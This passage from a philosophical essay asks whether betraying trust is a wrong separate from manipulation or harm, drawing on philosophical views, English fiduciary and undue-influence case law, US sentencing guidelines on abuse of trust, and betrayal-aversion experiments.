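Greenspan thinks the wrong of manipulation depends on the relationship, whereas Sophie Gibert thinks it depends on the victim's other rights. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) discusses several of her counterexamples. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters so that he is willing to pay more for a sweater. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping he will try something reckless. Both make their targets reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither wrongs them.

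She uses cases like these to argue for the rights reduction. In the summary in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), a guide to the journal issue containing her paper, she explains that the rights a wrongful manipulator infringes are rights against other people's interference. People sometimes call these autonomy rights, but she denies that they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

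Many of Gibert's examples come from shops, courtrooms and games, where nobody expects much goodwill from the other side. Suppose the customer goes shopping with his brother instead, and his brother leads him past the suits first to get him to buy a warmer sweater than he had planned. The customer wears it happily for years. If he found out what his brother had done, he could fairly ask, "Why didn't you just tell me to get a warmer one?" It would be strange to ask the saleswoman that. So even if Gibert is right that worsening a stranger's reasoning need not wrong him, doing the same to someone who trusts you might wrong them.

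Medicine provides a more serious case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear it has a 90 per cent survival rate than if they hear it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. Suppose Helen trusts a surgeon who has treated her for years. He knows she needs an operation and that any mention of dying will frighten her out of it, so he tells her only that 90 per cent of patients survive. She agrees, recovers fully and lives twenty years longer than she would have without it.

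On Gibert's view, the surgeon wronged Helen only if he infringed one of her other rights. The obvious candidate is her right over her own body, because a surgeon may not operate without valid consent. Many medical ethicists think that manipulation makes consent invalid, but they disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation. If Helen's consent was valid despite the way he presented the odds, and she had no other right to hear them put differently, he did not wrong her.

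Defenders of this sort of framing point out that a doctor has to present the odds in some way. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to knock a rival candidate off the train just as the doors close. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him. Likewise, the surgeon had to choose some wording, but he chose this one to get round Helen's fear.

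Suppose the surgeon does the same to Joan, who needs the same operation but has never trusted him. She believes the figure because she has also seen it in a hospital leaflet, and the framing works on her as it did on Helen. She too recovers and gains twenty years. If the framing invalidated their consent, he infringed both women's rights over their bodies. Helen seems to have a further complaint, because she relied on him to help her think about the decision, while Joan never expected that of him.

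The harm-only view has difficulty explaining why Helen's trust should count against the surgeon. Suppose that this framing persuades eight in ten patients who trust him but only five in ten who don't, and that each operation adds twenty years of life. The expected gain is sixteen years for a patient who trusts him (0.8 × 20) and ten for one who doesn't (0.5 × 20). Trust therefore increases the expected benefit, but it would be odd for the surgeon to offer that as an excuse for manipulating Helen.

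The defender can reply that the surgeon might have been wrong about what was best. Helen knows less than he does about operations but more about what a one-in-ten chance of dying would mean to her, particularly if her daughter is getting married next month. Because she trusted him, she was less likely to ask a question that would have brought this out. That is a good general reason for doctors not to manipulate patients. But we can suppose that this surgeon knew about the wedding, and that Helen would have chosen the operation anyway if she had been calm enough to think about it. Her complaint may then be weaker, but it doesn't obviously become the same as Joan's.

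### One more right, or none

If Helen does have a further complaint, Gibert could add a right not to have one's trust betrayed to the list of rights that a manipulator can infringe. This would fit the basic structure of Gibert's view, because it would be a right other than the right not to be manipulated. It would also make that view compatible with the separate-wrong view, because saying that the surgeon owed Helen a further duty is much the same as saying that she had a further right against him.

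Adding a right to have one's trust respected raises two difficulties. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gibert needs independent reasons to believe in the rights she appeals to, since otherwise she could invent one for every awkward case. This right has some independent support, because people can betray trust without manipulating anyone, as Sara does when she leaves the mice unfed. Second, Gibert's rights are rights against interference, but Andy's complaint in that example is that Sara did nothing. A right to have one's trust respected seems closer to the right to have a promise kept.

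If Gibert leaves a right against betrayal off her list of rights, betrayal is not a separate wrong on her view. Helen and Joan then have the same complaint about their bodies, or none, and Helen's feeling that her surgeon did something worse to her needs another explanation. The harm-only view offers one, since people generally suffer more when someone they trust manipulates them, but Gibert's view doesn't require that explanation. Whether she can accept betrayal as a separate wrong depends on which rights people have, and she has not offered a full theory of those rights.

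Parmer makes a similar criticism using an example that Gibert discusses. A woman truthfully tells a man who is not tall that her friend has only ever dated tall men. She hopes he will conclude that the friend isn't interested in him and go out with her instead. Gibert says that the woman infringes the man's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert assumes this right without a theory of why people have it, and that any such theory would have to forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation. He adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated, so if manipulation as such never wrongs them, Gibert needs to explain why so many of them are mistaken.

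Parmer also doubts that her counterexamples are as innocent as she thinks. American football and rugby both penalise some attempts to trick or unsettle people, and lawyers disagree about how far an advocate may go to win over a jury. When manipulation is acceptable, he thinks convention makes it so. Knocking someone out is normally wrong, but boxers give up their right to object by entering the ring. People who join a game or business negotiation may similarly give up their right to object to manipulation.

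Gibert answers that they can't have given up that right altogether, because some tactics remain wrong. A negotiator may flatter a man, but she may not bring up a painful secret to make him too ashamed to bargain. Parmer replies that the man can still complain about the invasion of his privacy, even if he can't complain of manipulation. In the same way, someone who lets a visitor into her house can still object if he breaks down the door. Parmer's reply seems right, and it helps with the surgeon's case. Patients don't enter a contest with their doctors, so neither Helen nor Joan has given up the right to object to manipulation. But this means they have the same complaint, and we were looking for one that only Helen has.

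Massimo Renzo, who also criticised Gibert's view in 2025, locates the wrong in manipulation itself. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a manipulator exploits someone's capacity to act for reasons to serve his own ends. Even when the manipulator wants only what his target wants, Renzo says, "I am still imposing my end on you." With both Helen and Joan, the surgeon made the patient's recovery his own goal and used her reasoning to reach it, without leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

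Renzo's account therefore explains, without appealing to trust, how the surgeon could wrong a patient whose life he saved. Harmless cases count against the idea that manipulation is wrong only because of harm, but by themselves they don't favour explaining the rest of the wrong by betrayal rather than autonomy. Only the difference between Helen and Joan could favour betrayal, and a defender of autonomy might try to explain that difference too. He could say that Helen had handed part of her decision over to the surgeon, as Ulysses did to his crew, so the surgeon interfered with her autonomy more than with Joan's.

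Some philosophers doubt that autonomy gives us such a strong reason to object to manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves its target to make her own choice, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and denies that manipulation is presumptively wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, and that manipulation often acts as a "social lubricant" that helps people to cooperate and understand one another.

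If Cohen is right, the surgeon's framing is wrong only if something other than the manipulation itself makes it wrong, which might be Helen's trust. But Cohen's best cases are just as much a problem for the separate-wrong view. He counts it as manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go on. Friends do this all the time, and their friendship doesn't make it worse.

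### Lying to a four-year-old

Young children are a better case for separating trust from autonomy. Millum points out that they don't yet have stable values or the ability to decide what to do based on reasons. Where they can't make their own decisions, a parent who lies to them is not illegitimately replacing their judgement with her own. This changes as they grow up, and Millum thinks we should not manipulate a ten-year-old into playing with his friends, even if we know he would enjoy it. But small children trust their parents more completely than almost anyone trusts anyone else. Millum thinks a lie to a four-year-old usually betrays her to some degree, which it would hardly ever do if betrayal were only a kind of interference with autonomy.

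Suppose a four-year-old is about to have a vaccination and asks her mother whether it will hurt. Her mother knows it will, but says it won't. The needle hurts, and the child has forgotten about it by teatime. Another four-year-old asks the nurse the same question, gets the same answer and feels the same brief pain. Both children would have had the injection whatever anyone told them, so neither lie took a decision away from them. Still, the first child seems more justified in telling her mother "But you said it wouldn't hurt!" than the second would be in saying it to the nurse.

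Some people will reject this judgement and think that both lies were harmless kindnesses. Those who share it can't explain it by the pain, which was the same in both cases, or by autonomy, which was hardly at stake. The child's trust in her mother might explain it, but a mother also has duties to her daughter that do not depend on trust. She owed her daughter care even as a newborn, when the child could not have trusted anyone in the relevant sense. If parents also owe their children honesty about what is going to happen to them, the mother broke that duty, and would have broken it even if her daughter had learned never to believe her.

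## Breach of trust in law: a trustee's profit, a gift to a convent and a bank fraud

A mother owes her daughter care whether or not her daughter trusts her. English law puts fiduciaries, such as trustees, solicitors and company directors, under a comparable duty to act for another person's benefit. Judges have long had to decide what a fiduciary owes when he takes advantage of his position without causing anyone a loss.

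### A profit that cost nobody anything

C. W. Phipps left his estate in trust for his family. The estate included 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a struggling textile company. The trustees were his widow, who was over eighty and senile, his daughter Mrs Noble, and an accountant called Fox. Thomas Boardman was the trust's solicitor.

According to Viscount Dilhorne, one of the five judges in the House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), Boardman and Tom Phipps, one of the sons, attended the company's annual meeting in December 1956 on behalf of the trust. They found the directors hostile, and Boardman decided that only a controlling stake would improve matters. Fox would not consider letting the trust buy more shares "under any circumstances". So Boardman and Tom Phipps set out to buy shares for themselves, and wrote to Fox and Mrs Noble to explain the plan. Fox later testified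 that he had been "only too glad", because friendly owners would protect the trust's minority holding.

The two men eventually bought 14,567 shares and made the company more valuable. An encyclopedia article on the case, *Boardman v Phipps*, puts the trust's gain at £47,000 and the two men's at £75,000. Tom's older brother John, who was entitled to five-eighteenths of the estate, then sued for the same fraction of their profit, or about £20,800. He won at trial, in the Court of Appeal and, by three votes to two, in the House of Lords. The judges accepted that the two men had acted honestly and allowed them generous payment for their work, but would not let them keep the profit.

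Both sides in the House of Lords started from the same principle. The case note *Phipps v Boardman* quotes Lord Upjohn's version, that a fiduciary "must not make a profit out of his trust", which is part of a wider rule against letting duty and interest conflict. Boardman learned about the company and got the chance to buy its shares because he was acting for the trust. Lord Hodson and Lord Guest thought the information belonged to the trust. Lord Cohen doubted that information was property, but still held Boardman liable because of how he had obtained it. He added that the trustees might have asked Boardman whether they should try to buy the shares, and that Boardman could hardly have given impartial advice while buying them himself. Fox's approval was not enough, because consent counts only if it is fully informed and comes from everyone entitled to give it.

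Lord Upjohn and Viscount Dilhorne dissented. Lord Upjohn thought the rule applied only where a reasonable person would see a "real sensible possibility of conflict". He saw none here, because Fox would never have bought the shares.

The case resembles that of the friend who read the traveller's letters and resealed them, except that Boardman left the trust better off. A defender of the harm-only view can again appeal to risk, because a solicitor buying for himself may give bad advice. But if Lord Upjohn was right about the facts, there was hardly any risk either, and Boardman still had to pay. He tricked and pressured nobody, so the case isn't directly about manipulation, but it suggests that a person can owe loyalty beyond a duty not to cause harm.

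### A wrong, or only a deterrent?

Having to give up a profit does not show that Boardman wronged anyone. In *Bray v Ford* (1896), Lord Herschell called the ban on unauthorised profits an "inflexible rule", in a passage that McClean counts among the best known in the law of trusts, but he denied that the rule rested on morality. He thought it existed because self-interest is liable to sway people in positions of trust, and he said that someone could often break it without doing anything morally wrong.

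This kind of deterrent has to apply to honest people too. If solicitors could keep their profits whenever the client lost nothing, dishonest solicitors would say that their clients had lost nothing, and the clients could seldom prove otherwise. In *Parker v McKenna* (1874), a judge said that a client should not have to face the danger of an inquiry into whether they had suffered a loss. Wiss-Carline (2026), in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd*, lists the remark among the authorities behind the present law.

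Three businessmen challenged that law in the UK Supreme Court in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). They had diverted an opportunity from the firms they worked for and exploited it themselves. They asked the court to let a fiduciary keep any profit he could have made without breaking his duty. That change might have let Boardman keep his profit, since he would probably have got everyone's consent if he had explained everything and asked. All seven judges rejected the appeal, but they disagreed about what the rule is for.

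Lord Briggs, with whom three other judges agreed, said that the rule's essential purpose was deterrence. In a passage that Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits* quotes, he spoke of people "tempted by human frailty" to fall short of their loyalty. But he also held that paying over the profit is a duty in itself, not a remedy for an earlier wrong, because the money belongs to the client from the moment the fiduciary makes it. On this view, a solicitor who makes such a profit, discloses it and hands it over may have done nothing wrong.

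Lord Leggatt thought this was a mistake. In his view, the wrong is using a client's property, information or opportunities for one's own benefit, and giving up the profit is a remedy for that wrong, so the client must show that the breach caused the profit. Lord Burrows also treated the payment as a remedy for a wrong, but he did not think it mattered whether the fiduciary could have made the same money lawfully. Legal scholars also disagree. Robert Stevens of Oxford preferred Lord Briggs's analysis in an email to colleagues on the day of the judgment, *Rukhadze* (2025). Wilde, in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, questions the court's approach and, at least in part, the outcome.

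If Lord Leggatt or Lord Burrows is right, the law recognises a wrong to a particular person that doesn't depend on any loss, which is close to what the separate-wrong view describes. Lord Briggs's analysis also includes a duty to a particular person, which the fiduciary breaks if he keeps the money, but the reason for that duty may have little to do with him or his client. Suppose a museum forbids its guards to accept presents from visitors because a few guards might let thieves in. A guard who keeps a box of chocolates from a grateful tourist breaks a duty to his employer, but keeping them might not have been wrong if the museum had made no such rule.

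This is a general difficulty in drawing moral conclusions from law. Judges may want a rule even if breaking it is not always wrong, because it deters dishonesty or spares victims an impossible task of proof. Such a rule is weak evidence that each person who breaks it has done wrong. But judges have considered far more breaches of trust than philosophers have, and they have had to live with the consequences of their distinctions. If they have managed for generations with a duty of loyalty that can be breached without causing loss, such a duty is at least coherent and usable.

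Judges have sometimes given both kinds of reason at once. One example is *Hovenden & Sons v Millhoff* (1900), a bribery case that the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (2025). A supplier sold a firm £28,000 worth of cigars and cigarettes over many years and secretly paid the firm's buyers 2.5 per cent, or £700. A jury found that the prices had not been excessive and awarded the firm a farthing. The Court of Appeal awarded it the whole £700, reasoning that the supplier would have accepted £700 less if he had not had to pay the bribes. One of the judges, Romer LJ, wanted courts to make this assumption "in the interests of morality" and to discourage bribery, and was inclined to stop bribers from disproving it.

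Judges who plainly thought the bribes immoral still described the £700 as an overcharge, though they could have said that the buyers' disloyalty was enough. Perhaps they found it easier to justify an award of money by pointing to a loss, even one the jury had not found.

### The trusted car dealer

*Hopcraft* mainly concerned people who had bought cars on credit. Each dealer found the customer a lender, and the lender paid the dealer a commission that the customer knew little or nothing about. The customers argued that the dealers owed them a fiduciary's loyalty and that the commissions were therefore bribes or secret profits.

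The UK Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that everyone involved was pursuing their own interests, and that no reasonable onlooker would have thought a dealer who offered to find a suitable loan had stopped trying to profit from the sale. Some customers may well have trusted the dealer to get them the best terms, but that did not make him a fiduciary. A person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to put someone else's interests first, or by acting in a way that leads a court to treat him as if he had. The judges said that a relationship of trust and confidence is "the consequence, and not the cause, of a fiduciary duty". A householder can trust a plumber to do a job properly, and a diner can take a wine waiter's advice, but neither the plumber nor the waiter owes them undivided loyalty.

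One customer, Mr Johnson, won on different grounds. His lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to a quarter of the sum he borrowed and 55 per cent of the total interest and fees he paid. The documents gave the impression that the dealer had chosen from a panel of lenders, but this lender had a right of first refusal. The court held that Johnson's relationship with the lender was unfair under the Consumer Credit Act and awarded him the commission with interest. So he had a remedy even though nobody owed him loyalty, much as the customer who bought a bond from a cold caller has a complaint even though the caller never claimed to be on her side.

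The ruling limits what *Boardman* shows about trust. Boardman owed the family loyalty because he had taken on their affairs, and he would have owed it even if they had all suspected him from the start. As O'Neil pointed out, even a distrustful client can suffer a fiduciary betrayal. A court would order a crooked adviser to pay the same amount whether the client had admired him or never believed him. The law therefore gives some support to a separate duty of loyalty, but little to the idea that a client's trust creates a further duty.

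A defender of that idea can reply that courts enforce only some of our duties. If O'Neil is right, Sara owed Andy an apology for insulting him as well as for breaking her promise. No judge would try to separate the insult from the broken promise. That reply is fair, but the defender then has to find evidence for the further duty outside fiduciary law.

### Miss Allcard's gift

In other cases, trust itself alters a person's legal position. In 1871 a Miss Allcard, the daughter of a wealthy merchant, joined an Anglican sisterhood that did charitable work. She took vows of poverty and obedience and gave the sisterhood everything she then owned. In 1879 she left and became a Catholic. Six years later she sued the superior, Miss Skinner, to recover her property.

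The case had no obvious victim or villain. When the Spectator reported Miss Allcard's defeat at the first trial in February 1887, it described evidence that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer, before making the gift. Miss Skinner had kept nothing for herself, and the judges did not find that she had put any pressure on Miss Allcard beyond what the vows and rules of the order involved. But one of those rules forbade a sister to seek advice from outsiders without the superior's permission.

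In *Allcard v. Skinner*, three Court of Appeal judges applied the doctrine of presumed undue influence. The doctrine is for people who cannot prove that someone bullied or tricked them into a gift but can show that they were under another's influence. The court then cancels the gift unless the recipient proves that the giver made it freely. A Canadian judgment on the legal research site Alexi follows *Allcard* in requiring a "spontaneous act" by someone able to exercise an independent will.

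All three judges thought that the presumption applied to Miss Allcard, and that when she left she could have recovered whatever the sisterhood had not yet spent. But Lindley and Bowen decided against her because she had waited so long. She had been free of the order's influence since 1879 and had been able to consult lawyers, so they concluded that she had chosen to let the gift stand. Cotton disagreed and would have returned what was left. She lost because of what she did after leaving, so the decision casts no doubt on her complaint about the gift itself.

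The modern version of the doctrine comes from the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). Most of the appeals involved wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts and later said that their husbands had misled or pressed them. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, set out two things that a person has to show before the recipient must explain himself:

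- The other party had influence over her. A court takes this for granted between, for example, a solicitor and client, a doctor and patient, or a parent and young child. In other relationships, including marriage, she has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in him, or was otherwise dependent on him.
- The transaction calls for an explanation. A modest Christmas present to one's doctor doesn't, but giving him one's house does. Lord Nicholls thought that a wife who guarantees her husband's debts usually has an understandable reason, since his business may support them both.

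If she shows both, the recipient has to produce evidence that she acted freely. Evidence of independent advice often helps, but Lord Nicholls warned that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence.

In this version, the presumption of undue influence lets judges infer a wrong from incomplete evidence, because they can rarely see it directly. What passes between a patient and her doctor is usually private, and if she has given him her house for no good reason, a court may fairly suspect that he abused his position.

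Yet Cotton had said in *Allcard* that the court steps in on grounds of public policy, "not on the ground that any wrongful act has in fact been committed". Sir Martin Nourse quoted him with approval a few months after *Etridge*, in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002, BAILII), where an elderly man had given most of his savings to a neighbour who looked after him. Sir Martin said the gift would have failed even if her conduct had been beyond reproach. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports the case of a woman whose brother had given her his house. She protested that nobody had accused her of doing anything wrong, and the Court of Appeal replied that its power to intervene did not depend on a dishonest or wrongful act.

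### Impaired judgement or exploitation?

Two groups of scholars have tried to explain why courts cancel such gifts. In *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1995), Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued that the giver depended on the other person so heavily that her judgement was impaired, and her consent was too defective to support the gift. In their view, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. If a man types the wrong account number and sends a stranger £1,000, the stranger must give it back, although he has neither cheated nor pressured anyone. Birks and Chin thought an influential person may have to return a gift for a similar reason.

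Rick Bigwood replied in 1996 that courts intervene because the stronger party has exploited the other. In his view, the presumption allows courts to infer exploitation when the recipient can't show that he took proper care of the giver's interests. Bigwood can cite Lindley, who said in *Allcard* that the doctrine existed to save people from being victimised by others rather than from their own folly.

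The dispute resembles the one about betrayal. Birks and Chin think trust matters because of its effect on the person who trusts, just as the harm-only view says it matters because it lowers her guard. Bigwood thinks someone who has influence over another person has a responsibility not to misuse it. The match is imperfect, because a defender of the harm-only view can agree that the manipulator did wrong, while Birks and Chin's account allows a gift to be set aside even when nobody did. Bigwood's idea of exploitation also covers people who aren't trusted, such as the caller who rang the exhausted customer at eleven at night.

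Ordinary cases do little to decide between the two accounts, because evidence that a giver had independent advice supports the recipient on both. It suggests both that she could think for herself and that he wasn't trying to take advantage of her. A better test would be a case in which a priest refuses a parishioner's gift, sends her to a good solicitor at his own expense, and accepts only when she comes back a third time. Unknown to him, she has taken in none of the solicitor's advice, because she believes that the priest speaks for God. Birks and Chin would let her have the money back, but Bigwood would find it hard to say how the priest had exploited her.

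I think *Allcard* fits Birks and Chin better, despite what Lindley said. Miss Skinner gained nothing, and the judges would have made her return only what she still had, which is what one would ask of an innocent person who had received money by mistake. A swindler would still owe the money even if he had spent it on the poor. *Etridge* fits Bigwood better, since Lord Nicholls described undue influence as the misuse of a position of influence.

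The doctrine may cover two kinds of case. Some recipients exploit people who depend on them, and others accept too much from people who depend on them too heavily. A judge who cannot tell which has happened has good reason to cancel the gift either way, so the doctrine is poor evidence on the moral question. Miss Allcard could have recovered her property in 1879, but that doesn't establish whether Miss Skinner had wronged her.

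### The bank executive and the teller

Criminal courts must decide how much to blame an offender as well as who should keep the money. In the American federal courts, judges start with a level for the type of crime, add levels for anything that makes it more serious, and use a table to convert the total into an advisory range of months in prison. Under Guideline 3B1.3, set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* (2013), they add two levels if the offender abused a position of trust in a way that "significantly facilitated the commission or concealment of the offense".

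The rule remains in force. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2025) quoted the same words in the case of a man who had taken money for investments he never made. The U.S. Sentencing Commission adopted seven sets of amendments in April 2026, and Resch's *U.S. Sentencing Commission* (2026) does not list abuse of trust among their subjects. One change affects the rule indirectly. The commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), submitted to Congress with an effective date of 1 November 2026, removes the automatic two-level increase for a prison officer who helps someone escape, along with the note that kept judges from also applying 3B1.3 in such cases. Judges apply 3B1.3 fairly rarely; the commission's *Chapter Three Adjustments* records it in 1,145 of 66,130 guideline calculations in the 2025 fiscal year.

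Under the official commentary, a bank executive who runs a fraudulent loan scheme gets the increase, but an ordinary teller who steals from the till does not. Suppose the teller has worked at the branch for twenty years and is godmother to the manager's son, while the executive arrived last month and the directors already dislike him. If each steals $10,000, the manager will feel far more betrayed than the directors. But the teller's theft will show up when someone counts the till that evening, whereas the executive approves his own loans and may escape notice for years.

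Courts have explained the distinction in much the same way. An older version of the commentary, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *United States v. Odoms* (1992), required that the position do more than provide an opportunity that others could have had just as easily. The judge also discussed *United States v. Hill* (1990), in which an appeal court held that the main feature of a position of trust is the freedom to commit a wrong that is hard to detect. According to Lexplug's summary of *United States v. Reccko*, the court ruled that a police receptionist did not hold such a position, whether or not her colleagues liked and trusted her, because her job involved no professional or managerial discretion.

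The case of a part-time teller called Isaacson, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in 1998, tested the boundary. She earned $640 a month, and her managers let her skip the bank's security procedures. According to the report prepared for her sentencing, they did so because they placed an "extraordinary amount of trust" in her. Isaacson said that the branch was short of staff. On the report's account, personal trust had given an ordinary teller some of an executive's freedom. If Isaacson was right, she had the same freedom without that trust and could have hidden the theft equally well.

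The guideline fits the harm-only view because the increase depends on whether the offender's position helped the crime succeed or stay hidden. Trust had the same effects in the adviser's case, and they made his lie much more dangerous than the cold caller's. The same two-level increase applies to an offender who uses a special skill, such as a chemist who makes illegal drugs, even if he betrayed no one, which strengthens the fit. So does a 2012 ruling by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire that the victim need not be the person who trusted the offender. Under that ruling, an employee who exploits his employer's trust to defraud outsiders can receive the increase, although the outsiders have little reason to complain that he betrayed their trust. Some other federal courts disagree and look for a relationship of trust with the victim, which would make the rule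 more like a penalty for betrayal.

But the guideline measures more than harm, because judges count the victim's loss separately. Isaacson's calculation began at level 4, rose by 8 because she had taken more than $70,000, and fell by 2 because she admitted her guilt. That put her at level 10, with a range of six to twelve months. The increase for abuse of trust would have taken her to level 12, with a range of ten to sixteen months. So two people can cause equal losses and face different sentences because only one abused a position of trust.

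A defender of the harm-only view will say that the extra months reflect the risk such an offender imposes, because his crime was likely to cause larger losses and last longer, even if the police happened to catch him early. Difficulty of detection is also a reason for heavier punishment, since a better chance of getting away with a crime makes it more attractive. Either reason would justify the increase without reference to betrayal.

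The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives another reason in a background note in *Role in the Offense* (2005), which is that people who abuse positions of trust "generally are viewed as more culpable". This sounds like a claim that their crime is graver in itself, but the commission makes the same remark about people who use special skills and impostors who persuade a victim that they hold a position of trust. Judges also add two levels when an offender knowingly picks an unusually vulnerable victim, such as someone confused by age or illness. Trust, skill and a victim's weakness thus receive the same weight. This fits the view that an offender who exploits trust commits one graver wrong, and gives no sign of a second wrong that only a trusted person can commit.

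None of these rules would much help the woman who lent £500 to a friend who had invented a daughter in hospital. He was not managing her affairs, and his position did not give him the kind of discretion that the guideline requires. She could sue him for deceit, but she could sue the stranger at the station for the same sum on the same grounds. A defender of the harm-only view may take this as support, but courts have practical reasons for treating the two men alike. To make the friend pay extra, a judge would have to decide how close he and the woman had been, relying mostly on their own testimony after they had fallen out.

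## How people judge betrayal: experiments with air bags, trust games and AI

The U.S. Sentencing Commission defended longer sentences for abuse of trust partly by arguing that people generally see such offenders as more culpable. Experiments suggest that people do. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published five studies of what they called betrayal aversion. They looked at cases in which a person or product causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, such as a security guard who robs the shop he guards. Participants wanted a heavier punishment for an offender who had a duty to protect the victim than for one who did the same thing without that duty.

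This finding doesn't show whether participants thought the guard's crime did more harm, was graver in itself or included a second wrong. Koehler and Gershoff later attributed the reaction to harm. In their account, the shop loses its goods whoever steals them, but a guard's theft also makes the owner less able to trust other guards and damages his sense of social order. If so, people who compared the guard with an ordinary thief were not comparing equal harms.

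The participants may not have been responding to trust either. If a guard steals from a shopkeeper who never trusted him, the shopkeeper can still complain that he hired the guard to prevent theft. The guard's duty, like the adviser's duty to his distrustful client, doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts him.

### Choosing the more dangerous car

Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, the driver's chance of dying from the impact was 2 per cent in Car A and 1 per cent in Car B, but Car B also carried a one in 10,000 chance that the air bag would kill the driver as it inflated. More than two-thirds of participants chose Car A. Most people made the same kind of choice about vaccines and smoke alarms.

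Out of 10,000 drivers in such accidents, 200 would die in Car A and 101 in Car B. The participants understood the figures. When the researchers offered risks of 2 per cent and 1.01 per cent, without saying that the air bag might kill anyone, people preferred the smaller one. So those who chose Car A accepted a hundred more deaths from impact to avoid one from an air bag. If they cared only about how bad each death was, they must have thought a death from an air bag was at least a hundred times as bad as one from the impact.

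Physical harm can't explain this, because the driver dies either way. Koehler and Gershoff suggested that the choice might still be reasonable, because a death caused by an air bag may also make the victim's family and friends lose faith in car makers and in the government agencies that check their products. That is true, but the hundred drivers who die from the impact have families too, and the mistrust following one death seems unlikely to outweigh all of that.

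Dread is a better explanation, because everyone who drives Car B could feel it, not just the one driver the air bag kills. Suppose one driver in a hundred ever has a serious accident. Choosing Car B would then lower a driver's chance of dying by only about one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.0099). A nervous person might reasonably give that up to avoid years of worrying about the air bag. But drivers of Car A are about twice as likely to die in a serious accident, so they have more reason to worry, and we still need to explain why the smaller danger frightens people more.

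The aversion seems to depend partly on how people picture the danger. Koehler and Gershoff (2011) reported in *Safety First?* that more people chose the safer product when they introduced positive imagery or displayed the risks visually. The aversion also weakened when the product's "betrayal" was an omission rather than an action. This suggests that people may have been avoiding more than betrayal. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to let one happen, and some parents refuse a vaccine because they mind a small risk from the injection more than a larger risk from the disease. An air bag that kills its driver would trouble such people even if they never thought of it as a betrayal.

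People were also more willing to choose the safer product for someone else than for themselves. If they had believed death by air bag was a hundred times worse, they should have wanted to spare others that death too. At least some of them seem to have been avoiding an unpleasant feeling, like the woman on the glass floor who is afraid but believes the floor is safe.

The reaction is also less common in some studies than in the original ones. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment with 888 Americans in March 2021. Just over a third of participants showed betrayal aversion, compared with the two-thirds who had rejected the safer car. Betrayal aversion reduced acceptance of vaccines by 8 to 26 per cent, which could still matter a great deal during an epidemic.

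### Ten dollars and a stranger

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people avoid risks that, unlike those from an air bag, depend on someone else's choice. They recruited 145 students in the Boston area. Some of them had to decide, as the first player in a game, whether to take a safe option that paid each player $10 or leave the outcome to a stranger. The stranger could then choose $15 for each of them, or $22 for himself and $8 for the first player.

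The researchers asked first players how likely the stranger would have to be to choose the equal split before they would take the risk. They asked two other groups the same question, but chance decided the outcome. In one group, a second player received money but made no decision, and in the other there was no second player.

| What decided the outcome | First players | Average chance of $15 they demanded | Median |
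|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's choice | 31 | 54% | 50% |
| Chance, with a second player receiving money | 29 | 32% | 29% |
| Chance, with no second player | 25 | 37% | 30% |

Someone who cared only about his own average winnings would accept any chance of getting $15 above about 29 per cent. If p is that chance, the gamble pays 15p + 8(1 − p) on average, which equals the safe $10 when p is 2/7. People who gambled on chance required odds close to that figure, but those who relied on a stranger required much better odds. Nine of the 31 strangers, or 29 per cent, chose the equal split. This was less than the typical first player required, so he kept the safe $10.

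Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to a "betrayal cost", an extra loss that people expect to suffer if the stranger takes the larger share. We can estimate its size from their averages if we treat every dollar as equally valuable. A person who demands a 54 per cent chance is then acting as if the bad outcome were worth about $4.10, compared with about $7.60 for a person who demands 32 per cent. So the first players behaved as if the bad outcome were worth roughly $3.50 less when it came from a stranger's selfishness than when it came from bad luck.

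But the participants may have disliked something other than betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser mention that people might dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, putting him in an awkward position or owing their winnings to his kindness. They think betrayal is the better explanation, because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had accepted a good wage and then shirked. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because an employer may want to punish a shirker afterwards even if the fear of betrayal didn't affect the wage he offered.

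The basic result seems to hold outside Boston. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) ran similar games in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found that people were generally less willing to take a risk when it depended on another person. This aversion also seems to differ from ordinary caution. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* introduced a way to measure it in individuals, and found no significant link between it and a general dislike of risk.

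### What the investor never finds out

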